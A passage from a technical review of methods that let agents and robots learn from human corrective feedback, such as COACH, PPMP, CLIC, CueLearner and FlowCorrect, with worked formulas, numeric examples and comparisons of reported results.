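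The agent can also use this uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. Earlier systems that learn from demonstrations usually ask in unfamiliar states. Wout and colleagues argue that a system using corrections should ask about unfamiliar actions, because a single correction doesn't reveal the right action and the teacher may need to give several in the same state. They tested this only with a simulated teacher, which was more likely to give feedback when σ_h was higher.

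On the pendulum, the average step started large and shrank as training went on, and it shrank more slowly when a fifth of the simulated teacher's corrections pointed the wrong way. The agent improved faster at first than with COACH but ended at a similar level. In the pole-balancing task, Wout and colleagues also compared the adaptive step with a fixed step of 0.4. The adaptive step and asking for feedback each helped, and combining them worked best. The adaptive steps averaged only about 0.04, a tenth of the fixed one, so part of the gain may have come just from taking smaller steps. A comparison with a fixed step of 0.04 would have tested this.

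The advantage mostly disappeared with human teachers. Four people trained agents with both methods, and the agents reached top performance on the pendulum and the pole with either one. Wout and colleagues noticed that people pressed again when a correction seemed too weak. A person can therefore make up for a poorly chosen step size, but the simulated teacher couldn't because it gave feedback at a set rate. Gaussian Process Coach clearly did better at landing a spacecraft, but COACH failed there because its hand-designed features couldn't cope with the larger state space.

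### The PPMP selector

PPMP also bases the size of the change on uncertainty, but it adjusts the action before the motor receives it. Its actor network has ten output layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers, and each head proposes its own torque. The agent picks one head at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. The spread of the ten proposals indicates the actor's uncertainty.

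When the teacher presses a button, a component called the selector does the following:

1. It computes S_policy, the variance of the ten proposed torques. With several action dimensions, this is a covariance matrix, which also records how the dimensions vary together.
2. It compares S_policy with S_feedback, a constant that represents the imprecision of the teacher's advice: G = S_policy (S_policy + S_feedback)⁻¹. With one torque, this is just S_policy divided by the sum.
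3. It changes the action to a = a_proposed + (G c_s + c_o) h, where c_s and c_o are constants.

The proposed action comes from the active head or from PPMP's network for predicting corrected actions, but the variance always comes from the heads. With two or more action dimensions, Scholten and colleagues' formula, taken literally, adds the offset for one dimension to all the others. In the spacecraft task, a press for more main-engine thrust would then also turn the craft. Presumably the offset should apply to each dimension separately.

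Scholten and colleagues derive G from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed exactly, such as a ship's position. The filter combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. If the prediction has a variance of 4 and the measurement a variance of 1, the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way from the prediction to the measurement. PPMP treats the policy as the prediction and the press as the measurement. G is close to 1 when the heads disagree, which makes the correction large, and falls towards 0 when they agree.

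A Kalman filter multiplies its gain by the gap between measurement and prediction. PPMP can't compute that gap because a press supplies no measured torque, so it multiplies its gain G by a constant c_s set by the designer. G determines what fraction of c_s to apply, but it does not measure how far away the right torque is.

The other constant, c_o, sets the smallest step. Scholten and colleagues assume that a teacher corrects an action only when it is wrong by more than some distance d, because smaller errors are too fine to judge. If the error is larger than d, a step of 2d is less than twice the error, so it brings the action closer to the right one. They therefore set c_o = 2d.

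Without this minimum, a press would barely change the torque if all ten heads agreed on a bad value. The teacher would see no response, and the information in the press would also be lost, because PPMP stores the torque that the motor received and not the press itself.

### Does the step shrink on the pendulum?

The published settings are d = 0.125 and c_s = 0.5. Scholten's thesis specifies that both are fractions of the full action range. The pendulum's torque runs from −2 to 2, a range of 4, so in torque units d = 0.5, c_o = 1 and c_s = 2. The size of the correction is

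1 + 2G,

which lies between 1 and 3. If the agent proposes −1.5 and the teacher presses "more", the pendulum receives −0.5 when G is near 0 and 1.5 when G is near 1. A step of 3 is three quarters of the range, so with G near 1, "more" produces the maximum torque from any starting point of −1 or above.

G depends on the feedback variance S_feedback, which Scholten and colleagues set to 10⁻⁸. If that value is in squared torque units, it implies that the teacher's advice is accurate to about 0.0001, which is 5,000 times finer than d = 0.5, the smallest error the teacher is assumed to be able to judge. The table gives the resulting steps for different amounts of disagreement between the heads. Its last two columns instead use d² = 0.25 as the feedback variance, to match the teacher's assumed precision.

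| Standard deviation of the ten torques | G with variance 10⁻⁸ | Step | G with variance 0.25 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the published variance, the step stays close to 3 until the heads' outputs differ by only about a thousandth of a torque unit. The heads are ten separately adjusted output layers, so their outputs probably differ by more than that in most states. They might be that close where every head outputs the maximum torque, because the output function flattens near the limits and reduces the differences between them. Elsewhere, PPMP probably makes corrections of nearly the same size from the first episode to the last.

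This holds for either choice of units. If the variance refers to fractions of the range, the advice counts as accurate to 0.0004 torque units instead of 0.0001. The thesis gives no unit and lists the variance as 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁸, which would make the step start to shrink even later.

Scholten and colleagues say that corrections become subtler as the policy converges, but the paper's plots show returns and feedback rates, not correction sizes. Their other settings may explain why the feedback variance is so small. The actor's weights start close to zero, so the heads may start close together and diverge later. In that case, a realistic feedback variance would have made corrections smallest at the beginning, when Scholten and colleagues wanted them largest.

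PPMP succeeded with these settings, which according to the thesis are meant to cause "great perturbations". But its success is weak evidence for matching the size of a correction to the agent's uncertainty, because a fixed step of three quarters of the range would have behaved almost identically.

### Letting the teacher show the size

The program doesn't have to guess the size if the teacher has a better interface than two buttons. Pan, Cheng and Hughes (2025), in *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation*, gave an expert a handle that moves and turns in every direction. The robot follows its own policy, and when the expert moves the handle, the program adds the displacement v to the policy's action. After the expert lets go, the offset fades:

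a′ = a + v(1 − r)^(t − t₀),

where t₀ is the time step of the last correction and r is the decay rate. If the expert shifts the gripper by 20 mm and r is 0.1, about 12 mm of the shift remains after 5 steps and 2.4 mm after 20. With r = 0.5, only 0.6 mm remains after 5 steps. Pan and colleagues recommend fast decay for short, quick tasks and slow decay for long, complex ones.

The offset fades gradually because an error usually lasts for more than one time step. A gripper that is too far left now will probably still be too far left a moment later, so the expert would have to repeat a correction that disappeared at once. Pan and colleagues compared the method with takeover in two tasks, picking an artificial raspberry and wiping a stain off a whiteboard. With decaying offsets, the expert had to intervene in about 30% fewer time steps. This measure doesn't count the steps in which an old offset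 is still moving the robot, and those steps are harmless only if the offset is still in the right direction.

*FlowCorrect*, by Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026), adds smoothing. A robot arm follows a policy that has learned from eight demonstrations, and the teacher watches with a virtual-reality controller in hand. To correct the arm, they hold down a button and move the controller. The program measures how far the controller has moved and turned since the button went down (Δp) and updates an offset b in two stages. Leaving aside the special arithmetic for rotations, the first stage is a low-pass filter, which smooths out jerks:

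b̃_t = b_(t−1) + α(γΔp_t − b_(t−1)), with α = dt/(τ + dt).

The second limits how fast the offset can change:

b_t = b_(t−1) + clip(b̃_t − b_(t−1), r_max dt).

Here γ scales the hand movement, dt is the time between updates, τ sets the amount of smoothing, and the clip function limits the size of each change to r_max dt. The arm then moves to the policy's target plus the offset b_t. When the teacher releases the button, the offset decays as in Pan and colleagues' system.

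Suppose the teacher moves the controller 40 mm to the right, with invented settings of 0.5 for γ, 0.25 for α and a limit of 3 mm on how far the offset can change per update. The offset should end up at 20 mm. The filter alone would move it 5 mm in the first update, but the limit reduces this to 3 mm. Over the first six updates, the offset goes to 3, 6, 9, 11.8, 13.8 and 15.4 mm. This takes about 0.4 seconds, because the correction loop runs about 15 times a second. The policy issues new plans only about once a second, so without a separate loop the teacher might wait that long to see any response.

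A held nudge carries more information than a press, but the teacher has to judge a distance as well as a direction. The teacher still does less than in a takeover, because the policy continues to supply the underlying movement. Both systems train the robot without a reward, by having it reproduce the corrected movement (in *FlowCorrect* through a small add-on to the policy), so if the teacher nudges too far, the robot learns to go too far.

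### Coarse steps and fine steps

Scholten and colleagues argue for large steps because a small one can't move the action out of the wrong half of the range. If an untrained agent pushes the pendulum with −1.5 when it should push with 1.5, a correction of 0.2 barely helps, because the motor still works against the swing. The teacher would need 15 presses in a state that the pendulum passes through in a moment, whereas PPMP's step of 3 corrects the torque in one press.

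The same step is harmful once the agent can balance. Near the top, the right torque may differ from the agent's by only 0.2, and even PPMP's minimum step of 1 would overshoot it by 0.8. A correction is guaranteed to improve the action only if the teacher ignores errors smaller than half the step, which is 0.5 for the minimum step and 1.5 for a step of 3. The simulated teacher in the Delft experiments applied the 0.5 threshold exactly, but a person can't tell from watching a pendulum that the threshold exists.

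Shrinking the step on a fixed schedule doesn't fully solve this, since an agent may already balance well but still swing up badly. Gaussian Process Coach handles this better because its step depends on the state. Wout and colleagues plot an example in which the step has become small around the unstable balance point, where the teacher had alternated between the buttons, but remains larger elsewhere.

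The harm from an overly large step also depends on how the agent uses it. In PPMP, a bad correction also becomes a training example for the network that predicts corrected actions, so the agent may repeat the mistake in similar states early in training. But PPMP's critic learns from the results, and the agent can later reject such predictions. D-COACH has no critic and trains its policy to repeat the mistake until the teacher corrects it. On a physical robot, even one bad action may be unacceptable. Welte and colleagues designed *FlowCorrect* for policies that almost succeed, in tasks such as inserting a part with 5 mm of clearance, where a step of three quarters of the range would be far too large.

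Even a correction of the right size can do harm if it spreads to states that need a different one. In one *FlowCorrect* task, picking up a cube and placing it on a box, two of the difficult starting positions were close together but needed corrections in different directions. After training on both, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts from one position but only three of ten from the other, where it tended to apply the correction meant for the first.

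## How corrections are stored and applied to new states

A pendulum agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, because position and velocity are continuous. For a teacher's button press to have a lasting effect, the agent has to store it in some form and apply it to similar states, usually through a neural network. The choice of what to store matters because the agent keeps changing. A correction compares the right action with the one the agent took at the time, and the agent no longer takes that action once it has improved.

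### Storing a corrected action

D-COACH, described in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), stores each press as a pair of the state and the target action a + h × e, and trains its policy on these pairs without a reward. After each press, it trains first on the new pair, so that the press has an immediate effect, and then on a random batch of stored pairs. It also trains on a random batch every ten time steps, even if the teacher stays silent.

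Replaying old pairs matters more when feedback is occasional than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where every time step supplies new data. In tests with a simulated teacher, agents with a replay buffer learned more from corrections that were wrong 20% of the time than agents without one learned from perfect corrections.

The main test was a car-racing game in which the agent sees the track from above as a raw image and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The program first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The policy learned from these numbers, so it did not have to learn to interpret images from a few key presses. People taught the agent with four keys, each of which changed several controls at once. "Forward" increased acceleration and reduced braking, and "left" steered left and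 reduced acceleration, so the key settings already included some knowledge of driving.

After about 75 minutes with an experienced teacher, the agent averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations. The game counts as solved at 900, and the best reinforcement learning result in the comparison was 906. This is a strong result for so little training, though it comes from only one teacher. D-COACH also taught a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive around a physical track, first using both lanes and then only the right one.

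Pérez-Dattari and colleagues removed the separate autoencoder stage by training the image compression and the policy together. Ten people taught both versions for up to 20 minutes. The new version cut teaching time by about 45% in car racing and by more than 80% on a simulated Duckiebot track, mainly because nobody had to record demonstrations first. An experienced teacher used it to train a physical Duckiebot in six minutes. DDPG made no visible progress in 20 minutes on either simulated task.

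### Why old corrections go stale

D-COACH's buffer held at most 1,000 pairs in car racing and 200 in pole balancing, and new pairs replaced the oldest. An old target can undo improvements in the policy, but a small buffer discards most of these targets before they do much harm.

López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, points out that a small buffer can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train only on recent data. After a teacher has spent ten minutes correcting how the pendulum balances at the top, the buffer may contain no corrections from the swing-up. Further training can then ruin the swing-up, even though the teacher was happy with it. Long tasks with complex observations need more corrections than a small buffer can hold.

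López Bosque's alternative, BD-COACH, stores the state, the agent's action and the teacher's signal separately. A feedback model H(s, a) learns to predict the signal from the other two. To replay old experience, the program does the following:

1. It draws a batch of states from the buffer.
2. It computes the action that the current policy would take in each.
3. The feedback model predicts what the teacher would advise about that action.
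4. The policy moves in the predicted direction.

The model now treats an old press as evidence about the action the agent took at the time, rather than as a fixed target. If the teacher pressed "more" at a torque of −1 and "less" at 1.4, the model can learn that the advice switches from "more" to "less" somewhere between those values.

However, BD-COACH stores an action only when the teacher corrects it, so the feedback model gets no examples of actions that needed no change. If every press in some region was "more", nothing in the data trains the model to predict anything else there. Replay could then push the torque past the right value until the teacher notices and presses "less".

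### Storing a set of acceptable actions

*From Action Labels to Sets* (revised in 2026) keeps the old corrections but changes what they require of the policy. Its method, CLIC, takes a press to rule out some actions and leave a region of others acceptable.

To see how this works in two dimensions, take an agent that controls two torques, x and y, each between −1 and 1. In some state the right pair is (0.5, 0.2), but the agent applies a = (0, 0). The teacher signals "more x", which is the direction h = (1, 0). With e = 0.2, D-COACH would store the target (0.2, 0). CLIC builds a region around that direction:

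1. It places a corner at c = a + εeh, where ε sets the smallest change that counts as acceptable. With ε = 0.5, the corner is (0.1, 0).
2. It uses D-COACH's target as a positive example, a⁺ = (0.2, 0).
3. It creates negative examples at the same distance from the corner as a⁺, in directions that differ from h by an angle α. With α = 90°, these are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1).
4. It accepts every action that is closer to a⁺ than to any negative example.

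For the upper negative example, the last step requires

(x − 0.2)² + y² ≤ (x − 0.1)² + (y − 0.1)²,

which simplifies to y ≤ x − 0.1. The lower one gives y ≥ −(x − 0.1). The acceptable set is therefore

|y| ≤ x − 0.1,

a wedge that starts at the corner and opens to the right. Each edge lies halfway between h and a negative direction, so the opening angle equals α. The wedge covers about 20% of all torque pairs, and the right pair is among them even though the teacher's direction was about 22° off.

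Now suppose the agent improves, overshoots and applies (0.8, 0.2) in the same state. The teacher signals "less x". The new corner is (0.7, 0.2), and the new wedge opens to the left:

|y − 0.2| ≤ 0.7 − x.

The two wedges overlap in a rectangle with corners at (0.1, 0), (0.5, 0.4), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.2). This rectangle covers 4% of the torque pairs and still contains the correct pair. If the policy reaches (0.5, 0.2), neither correction pushes it away, whereas D-COACH's first target would pull it back towards (0.2, 0).

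CLIC trains the policy to put its probability inside the acceptable set A. The loss for one correction is

loss = −log π(a ∈ A | s),

where π(a ∈ A | s) is the total probability that the policy assigns to actions in the set. A policy with 20% of its probability inside has a loss of 1.61, and one with 90% inside has a loss of 0.11. The loss doesn't favour any particular action within the set.

The program can't compute that total exactly, so it samples candidate actions from the policy. It gives each candidate a membership score m(a), close to 1 well inside the set and close to 0 well outside, with a gradual change at the edge. The policy then trains towards the distribution

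π_target(a | s) ∝ m(a) × π(a | s).

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and membership scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score and rescaling the results gives target probabilities of 0.14, 0.64 and 0.21. The candidate outside the set loses most of its probability, while the two inside keep their ratio of three to one. Using the existing probabilities keeps each update close to what the policy has already learned from other corrections. When the experimenters weighted all candidates equally instead, performance dropped considerably.

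In practice, each correction adds its own loss, and the policy network has to find actions that satisfy all the corrections together. The program never computes the overlap of the wedges. That overlap has been proven to shrink to the right actions, but only for repeated corrections in one state and sets that always contain a right action. Across different states, CLIC relies on the network to generalise, as D-COACH does.

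### What sets gain under noisy and partial feedback

The experimenters tested CLIC on four simulated tasks, with a program acting as the teacher: pushing a T-shaped block, placing a nut on a peg, moving a can, and lifting an object with two arms. When the program supplied a complete action, CLIC could also use a ball around that action as the acceptable set. The table compares CLIC using each kind of set with Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation method that trains on exact actions. It shows average success rates, recomputed from the per-task results because some of the published averages don't match them.

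| Simulated feedback | CLIC, wedge | CLIC, ball | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Actions with random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% |
| Actions 45° off in direction | 88% | 96% | 30% |
| Relative corrections | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Actions for one of two arms | 99% | 92% | 90% |

Using sets barely hurts performance when the feedback is exact, and it helps a great deal when the feedback is noisy. The last row covers only the two-arm task, where the teacher corrected one arm at a time. Diffusion Policy also imitated whatever the other arm was doing, while the wedge left that arm's action largely unconstrained. The zero for balls under relative corrections shows that the shape of the set matters. A small ball around a slightly improved action usually excludes the right action, which may be much further away.

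BD-COACH averaged 39% with relative corrections. However, it used a simple policy that outputs one action per state, while the CLIC versions in the table used a more flexible network that can represent several good actions. CLIC with a simple policy averaged 65%, so the flexible policy accounts for part of the gap. On the peg task, BD-COACH beat this version of CLIC by 24% to 7%.

The simulated relative corrections were also more informative than button presses because they pointed exactly towards the right action, even in the 14 dimensions of the two-arm task. Someone with "more" and "less" buttons for two torques can indicate only eight directions, 45° apart, so the nearest one may be 22.5° off. The experiments used a wedge 30° wide for relative corrections, which tolerates an error of at most 15°. Buttons would need a wider wedge, so each press would rule out less.

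On a physical robot arm, people used a device that signals direction more finely. In 74 minutes of training with relative corrections, the robot learned to catch a ball swinging on a string. It caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. The teacher could correct the arm or the gripper separately, which helped because the ball moved too fast to correct both. To teach the robot to pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl, the teacher began with takeovers and switched to relative corrections once the robot was roughly right. The robot reached 90% success by episode 41.

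### Learning from steps that nobody corrected

CLIC ignores everything the robot does while the teacher is silent. Treating silence as approval would be risky, since the teacher may have let a mediocre action pass. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, use this experience without copying the old actions. In their method, SeRA, later versions of the policy propose new actions for earlier recordings. For a recording from round 5, for example, the program can compare the proposals of every version from round 6 to round 20. It accepts the latest proposal only if the versions roughly agree.

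Since several versions can share the same mistake, SeRA treats a ball of actions around the proposal as acceptable, rather than training on the proposal as an exact target. The ball is just large enough to reach the robot's original action. In one dimension, if the robot applied a torque of 0.4 and the later policy proposes 1.2, any torque from 0.4 to 2 is acceptable. In a tomato-picking task on a physical robot, SeRA succeeded 80% of the time, against 40% for a version of set-based learning that used only the human corrections. Both had the same human feedback, given as takeovers, and the same training budget.

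If the later policy proposes almost the same action as before, the ball is tiny, and training mostly keeps the policy doing what it already does. This is harmless if the action was right, but it seems to give little protection against an error that no version of the policy has corrected.

### A separate predictor beside the actor

PPMP's predictor, a network that predicts corrected actions, learns from a buffer of up to 1,600 examples. The critic chooses between the predictor's torques and the actor's own, and the actor never copies the predictor's.

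The stored actions also become outdated in PPMP. Scholten and colleagues describe them as coarse improvements for exploration and expect the actor to eventually outperform the predictor. The agent can then stop using the predictor without the actor unlearning anything.

However, the predictor has been trained on only a few corrections, so it tends to output nearly the same torque across many similar states. If the agent keeps using these torques, the main replay buffer fills with experience in which the action hardly varies.

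This is a problem when the actor relies on the critic to decide which way to change its torque. Suppose the predictor always outputs a torque within 0.01 of 1.2 in some region. The critic can learn the value of a torque near 1.2, but not whether a larger torque would be better. If two estimates agree at 1.2, but one rises by 50 per unit of torque and the other falls by 50, they differ by at most 1 anywhere in this data, which is easy to miss when the values are around −400. The actor follows the critic's slope, so it may change its torque in the wrong direction.

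Scholten and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on data from an unchanging policy makes learning unstable, presumably through overfitting. They also suspect the optimiser, which sets how much each weight changes per update. Repetitive data makes its gradient estimates look more reliable than they are, so it may take steps that are too large.

They counter this in two ways before the critic's choice comes into play:

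- The predictor stays switched off for the first 1,500 uncorrected time steps, or about seven and a half pendulum episodes. The buffer first collects varied experience from the actor and its exploration noise.
- The program adds random noise to each predicted torque. The critic then sees what happens on both sides of the prediction and can estimate a slope.

After 4,000 steps, the critic starts choosing between the two networks, so their actions also alternate, which adds more variety. In the pendulum task, performance varied little over a wide range of both starting times.

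PPMP learned faster, performed more consistently, reached higher final performance and needed less feedback with the predictor than without it. Because the predictor was removed as a whole, this comparison doesn't show how much the noise or the delayed start contributed.

### Learning which way to improve

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a feedback model φ(s, a) that estimates the teacher's correction for any action, not just the one the agent took. GUIDE also trained a network to stand in for the person, but its network could only rate an action. CueLearner's gives a direction, so the program can apply it repeatedly:

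a_(k+1) = a_k + φ(s, a_k).

The starting point a₀ is the action the agent proposes. The program keeps refining it until the change becomes very small or it reaches a maximum number of steps, then executes the result.

The model learns from triples of state, action and direction h by minimizing the squared difference between φ(s, a) and εh, where ε is now a fixed step size. In the billiards task, ε was 5°, so an accurate model would correct a shot that is 20° off in four turns of about 5° each. Closer to the right direction, the labels for similar shots conflict, so the network's average of them shrinks towards zero. Unlike BD-COACH, CueLearner also stores cases where the teacher says an action is already right, which gives the model direct examples of when to stop.

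The designs use the same past button press differently. Suppose a pendulum agent once applied a torque of 0.4, the teacher pressed "more", and the program used a step of 0.5. The correct torque is 1.5, and the policy has since improved to 1.2.

| Design | What it stores | Effect of the old press on the policy's 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| D-COACH | Target of 0.9 | Pulls the policy back towards 0.9 |
| PPMP | Executed torque of 0.9 | The predictor offers about 0.9, which the critic can reject |
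| BD-COACH | Torque of 0.4 and "more" | The model has to guess the advice for 1.2 and trains the policy on its guess |
| CueLearner | Torque of 0.4 and "more" | The model has to guess the advice for 1.2 and changes the action directly |
| CLIC with ε = 0.3 | Any torque above 0.55 | None, since 1.2 is already acceptable |

A feedback model's predictions become less reliable as the action moves away from those the teacher has labelled. Applying the model several times makes this worse, because each refinement can move the action further from the labelled data. To counter this in CueLearner, the teacher can label the refined actions in another round, or the designer can limit how far the final action may be from the original.

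### Fewer labels in billiards and navigation

Schiavi and colleagues tested the method as a guide for exploration in two simulated tasks. In billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot and received a reward of 1 for pocketing a ball. In the other task, a four-legged robot used a laser scanner to reach a goal up to 15 metres away. It received 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and nothing otherwise. The feedback model learned from labels on random actions, then refined the agent's actions in every second episode for a fixed number of episodes. The resulting experience went into the replay buffer.

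With 500 to 1,000 labels, the billiards agent needed about a third fewer training steps than without guidance. An agent guided by good-or-bad labels needed five times as many labels for the same speed-up. In navigation, the robot made no progress without guidance because it so rarely reached the goal. It succeeded with 350 to 500 labels using CueLearner, but needed almost ten times as many with good-or-bad feedback.

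Part of the saving probably comes from the fact that random actions are rarely good. In billiards, a shot counted as good if it was within 5° of the right direction. Only about 3% of random shots are that close, so 500 labels on random shots would include about 14 positive ones. A directional label is also useful for every bad shot. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the saving was larger for the robot, which had a wider tolerance of 20°.

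Demonstrations were no better in billiards, but 50 to 100 of them were enough in navigation. Walking straight towards the goal worked nearly as well in navigation, and a network can learn to do that from very few examples.

Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons. To check that a person could supply them instead, the researchers labelled actions themselves as right, too far clockwise or too far counterclockwise. They collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes. The policy trained with these labels then guided a physical robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

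The learner in both tasks was a double deep Q-network, which has no actor. It estimates the value of each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest estimate. The method should also work with DDPG, since both algorithms can learn from actions they didn't choose, but these experiments didn't test that combination. The billiards agent used a discount rate of 0, so it learned to pocket a ball with the current shot and had no incentive to set up the next one.

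### Adapting a policy that already works

CueLearner can also correct a finished policy without changing its weights. Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's laser readings by 15° to simulate a badly mounted scanner, and the success rate fell from 93% to 72%. With 500 labels and a limit of 60° on the change to each action, the success rate recovered to 82%, and collisions fell from 24% to 15%. In another test, the robot learned from about 500 labels to pass obstacles on a chosen side. It did so in 96% of cases and reached its goal about as often as before.

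The method failed in a building-like environment with doorways, narrow corridors and thinner obstacles. The original policy succeeded 68% of the time there. Adaptation within the 60° limit lowered this to 65%. Allowing any change of direction lowered it to 61%, and collisions rose from 4% to 21%.

To find out whether the limit or the model was at fault, the researchers replaced the model with a program that planned paths through the environment. It reached only 73% within the 60° limit, but 93% without it. The robot therefore needed large changes of direction, which the limit ruled out and the learned model couldn't predict reliably. A feedback model trained on a few hundred labels seems to work for errors that are small and similar across states, like a tilted scanner, but not for finding a new route.

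### A small adapter on a frozen policy

In *FlowCorrect*, Welte and colleagues also leave the original policy unchanged. They add an adapter with about 10,000 trainable parameters and a gate that controls when the adapter is used. The base policy generates movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and shifts them a few times until they form a plan for the next 14 time steps. For each shift, the network outputs a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction to move the numbers.

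The adapter learns to change these velocities so that the plan ends at the teacher's corrected movement. If x is the current value, a_corr the corrected one and T the time left in the process, the velocity it should produce is

v = (a_corr − x) / T.

For example, if one coordinate is 0.2 halfway through a process of length 1, and the teacher's correction sets its final value to 0.8, the velocity should be (0.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2.

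An adapter trained only on failures could also change movements that were fine. To prevent this, a second small network, the gate, learns to predict from the scene whether the teacher will correct anything during the plan that follows. It switches the adapter on only if it estimates that a correction is more likely than not. The training data for each task also included five successful runs without corrections, so that both networks could learn where nothing should change.

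The experiments covered four tasks: placing a cube on a box, pouring from a cup, turning a cup upright, and inserting a part into an angle grinder. For each task, Welte and colleagues chose four situations in which the policy nearly always failed, recorded ten corrected runs of each, and then tested each situation ten times.

| Task | Successes before, out of 40 | With *FlowCorrect* | With the whole policy retrained |
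|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cube | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| Pouring | 4 | 32 | 40 |
| Turning a cup upright | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| Inserting a part | 0 | 32 | 32 |

*FlowCorrect* succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in every task. Retraining the whole policy on the same data did better on these situations, succeeding in 92% of attempts overall against 84% for *FlowCorrect*, but did worse across the wider workspace. Average success over a grid of 30 starting positions per task rose from 50% to 65% with *FlowCorrect* and to 58% with retraining. Retraining without the successful runs reduced it to 37%. *FlowCorrect* also trained in 30 minutes instead of 53 and used less than a quarter of the memory.

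Only part of the rise from 50% to 65% comes from generalisation. Three of the four corrected situations in each task lay within the same workspace. If they are among the 30 positions, fixing them accounts for about 8 of the 15 points. The rest would still be a gain in places the teacher never corrected, and average success rose in all four tasks. Without the gate, average success reached only 54%, which suggests that the gate prevents the adapter from interfering where the policy was already competent.

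The adapter performed worst when the object itself changed. When Welte and colleagues replaced the cup in the pouring task with a shorter one, the adapter raised success only from zero to two out of ten, while the retrained policy succeeded every time. They attribute this to the adapter mainly shifting the arm's position and not responding selectively enough to what is in the scene.

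## How the teacher's advice is weighed against the agent's own policy

Once an agent has stored some advice, it often has two suggestions for the same state, one from its own policy and one derived from the teacher's feedback. It can take only one action, so its designer needs a rule for choosing between the suggestions or combining them.

To compare the rules, suppose the pendulum agent can apply only three torques, with the values below in its current state. The agent learned the Q-values from its own experience, and Ĥ is the feedback that a TAMER-style model predicts for each torque.

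| Torque | Q-value | Agent's own probability | Predicted feedback Ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −404 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 0 | −400 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −402 | 0.3 | 1 |

On its own, the agent favours 0, while the teacher favours 1. Nothing in the numbers shows which of them is right.

### Biasing the choice and leaving the values alone

Knox and Stone looked for the best way to add a model of human feedback to an agent that learns from reward. They tried eight methods in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and retested the best four in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011). Two of the four affect only which action the agent takes:

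- Action biasing: the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), where β sets the weight of the feedback. It still learns from the plain Q-values.
- Control sharing: with probability β (capped at 1), the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Otherwise it chooses as it would on its own.

In the example, action biasing changes nothing until β passes 2, the gap between the Q-values of actions 0 and 1. Above that, the agent always prefers action 1. With control sharing, a β of 0.3 makes the agent follow the teacher 30% of the time.

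The other two methods change what the agent learns. One adds βĤ to the reward, and the other adds it to the Q-value during both choice and learning. In Mountain Car and a cart-pole balancing task, action biasing and control sharing did best and adding to the reward did worst. On the pole task, even the best weight for the added reward made no significant difference. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly. With action biasing, the agent tries what the teacher likes and then learns accurate values from the results, whereas changing the reward distorts those values.

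In those tests the person finished training before the agent began learning from reward, and β shrank after every episode. To let the teacher step in at any time, Knox and Stone made β depend on where the teacher has recently been active. The program describes each combination of state and action by a list of features f, with values from 0 to 1, and keeps a trace e for each feature. At every time step during training, it raises the traces of the features that are present:

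e_i ← min(1, e_i + 0.2 f_i).

When the teacher switches training off, the traces decay. The weight is

β = c × (Σ e_i f_i) / (Σ f_i),

where c is the largest value it can take.

Suppose a single feature covers the whole example and c is 4. Over the first three training steps in this state, β reaches 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, so the agent switches to torque 1 on the third step. If the trace is 1 when the teacher leaves and then decays by 1% per time step, the agent returns to torque 0 after 69 steps. In parts of the task that the teacher never commented on, β stays near zero.

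Knox and Stone tested this version with only three training sessions per condition, too few for statistical significance. In every condition the agent earned more reward than an agent without feedback, and training from the start helped more than training that began after 20 or 25 episodes.

Both rules have drawbacks. Action biasing needs a c that matches the scale of the Q-values. Knox and Stone used 100 in one task and 200 in the other, but only 2 and 1 for control sharing. Control sharing switches between two policies, which can make the agent so erratic that the teacher struggles to comment on individual actions. Neither rule accounts for how often the teacher is right.

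### Multiplying two sets of probabilities

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), used each "right" or "wrong" from the teacher as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the consistency of the feedback, the probability that a label is correct. The teacher approves a right action with probability C and a wrong one with probability 1 − C. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, then after n more approvals than disapprovals the probability that the action is right is

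P = Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ).

An approval and a disapproval cancel out, so only the difference between their counts matters. With C = 0.8, P is 80% after one net approval, 94% after two and 98% after three. With C = 0.55, it takes 14 net approvals to reach 94%. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and P stays at 50% however many arrive.

If only one action per state can be right, approving one also counts against the others. The feedback weight of an action is then C to the power of its own n, multiplied by 1 − C to the power of the sum of the others'. Suppose the teacher has approved torque 1 twice, with C = 0.8, and has said nothing about the other two. The agent multiplies the feedback weights by its own probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

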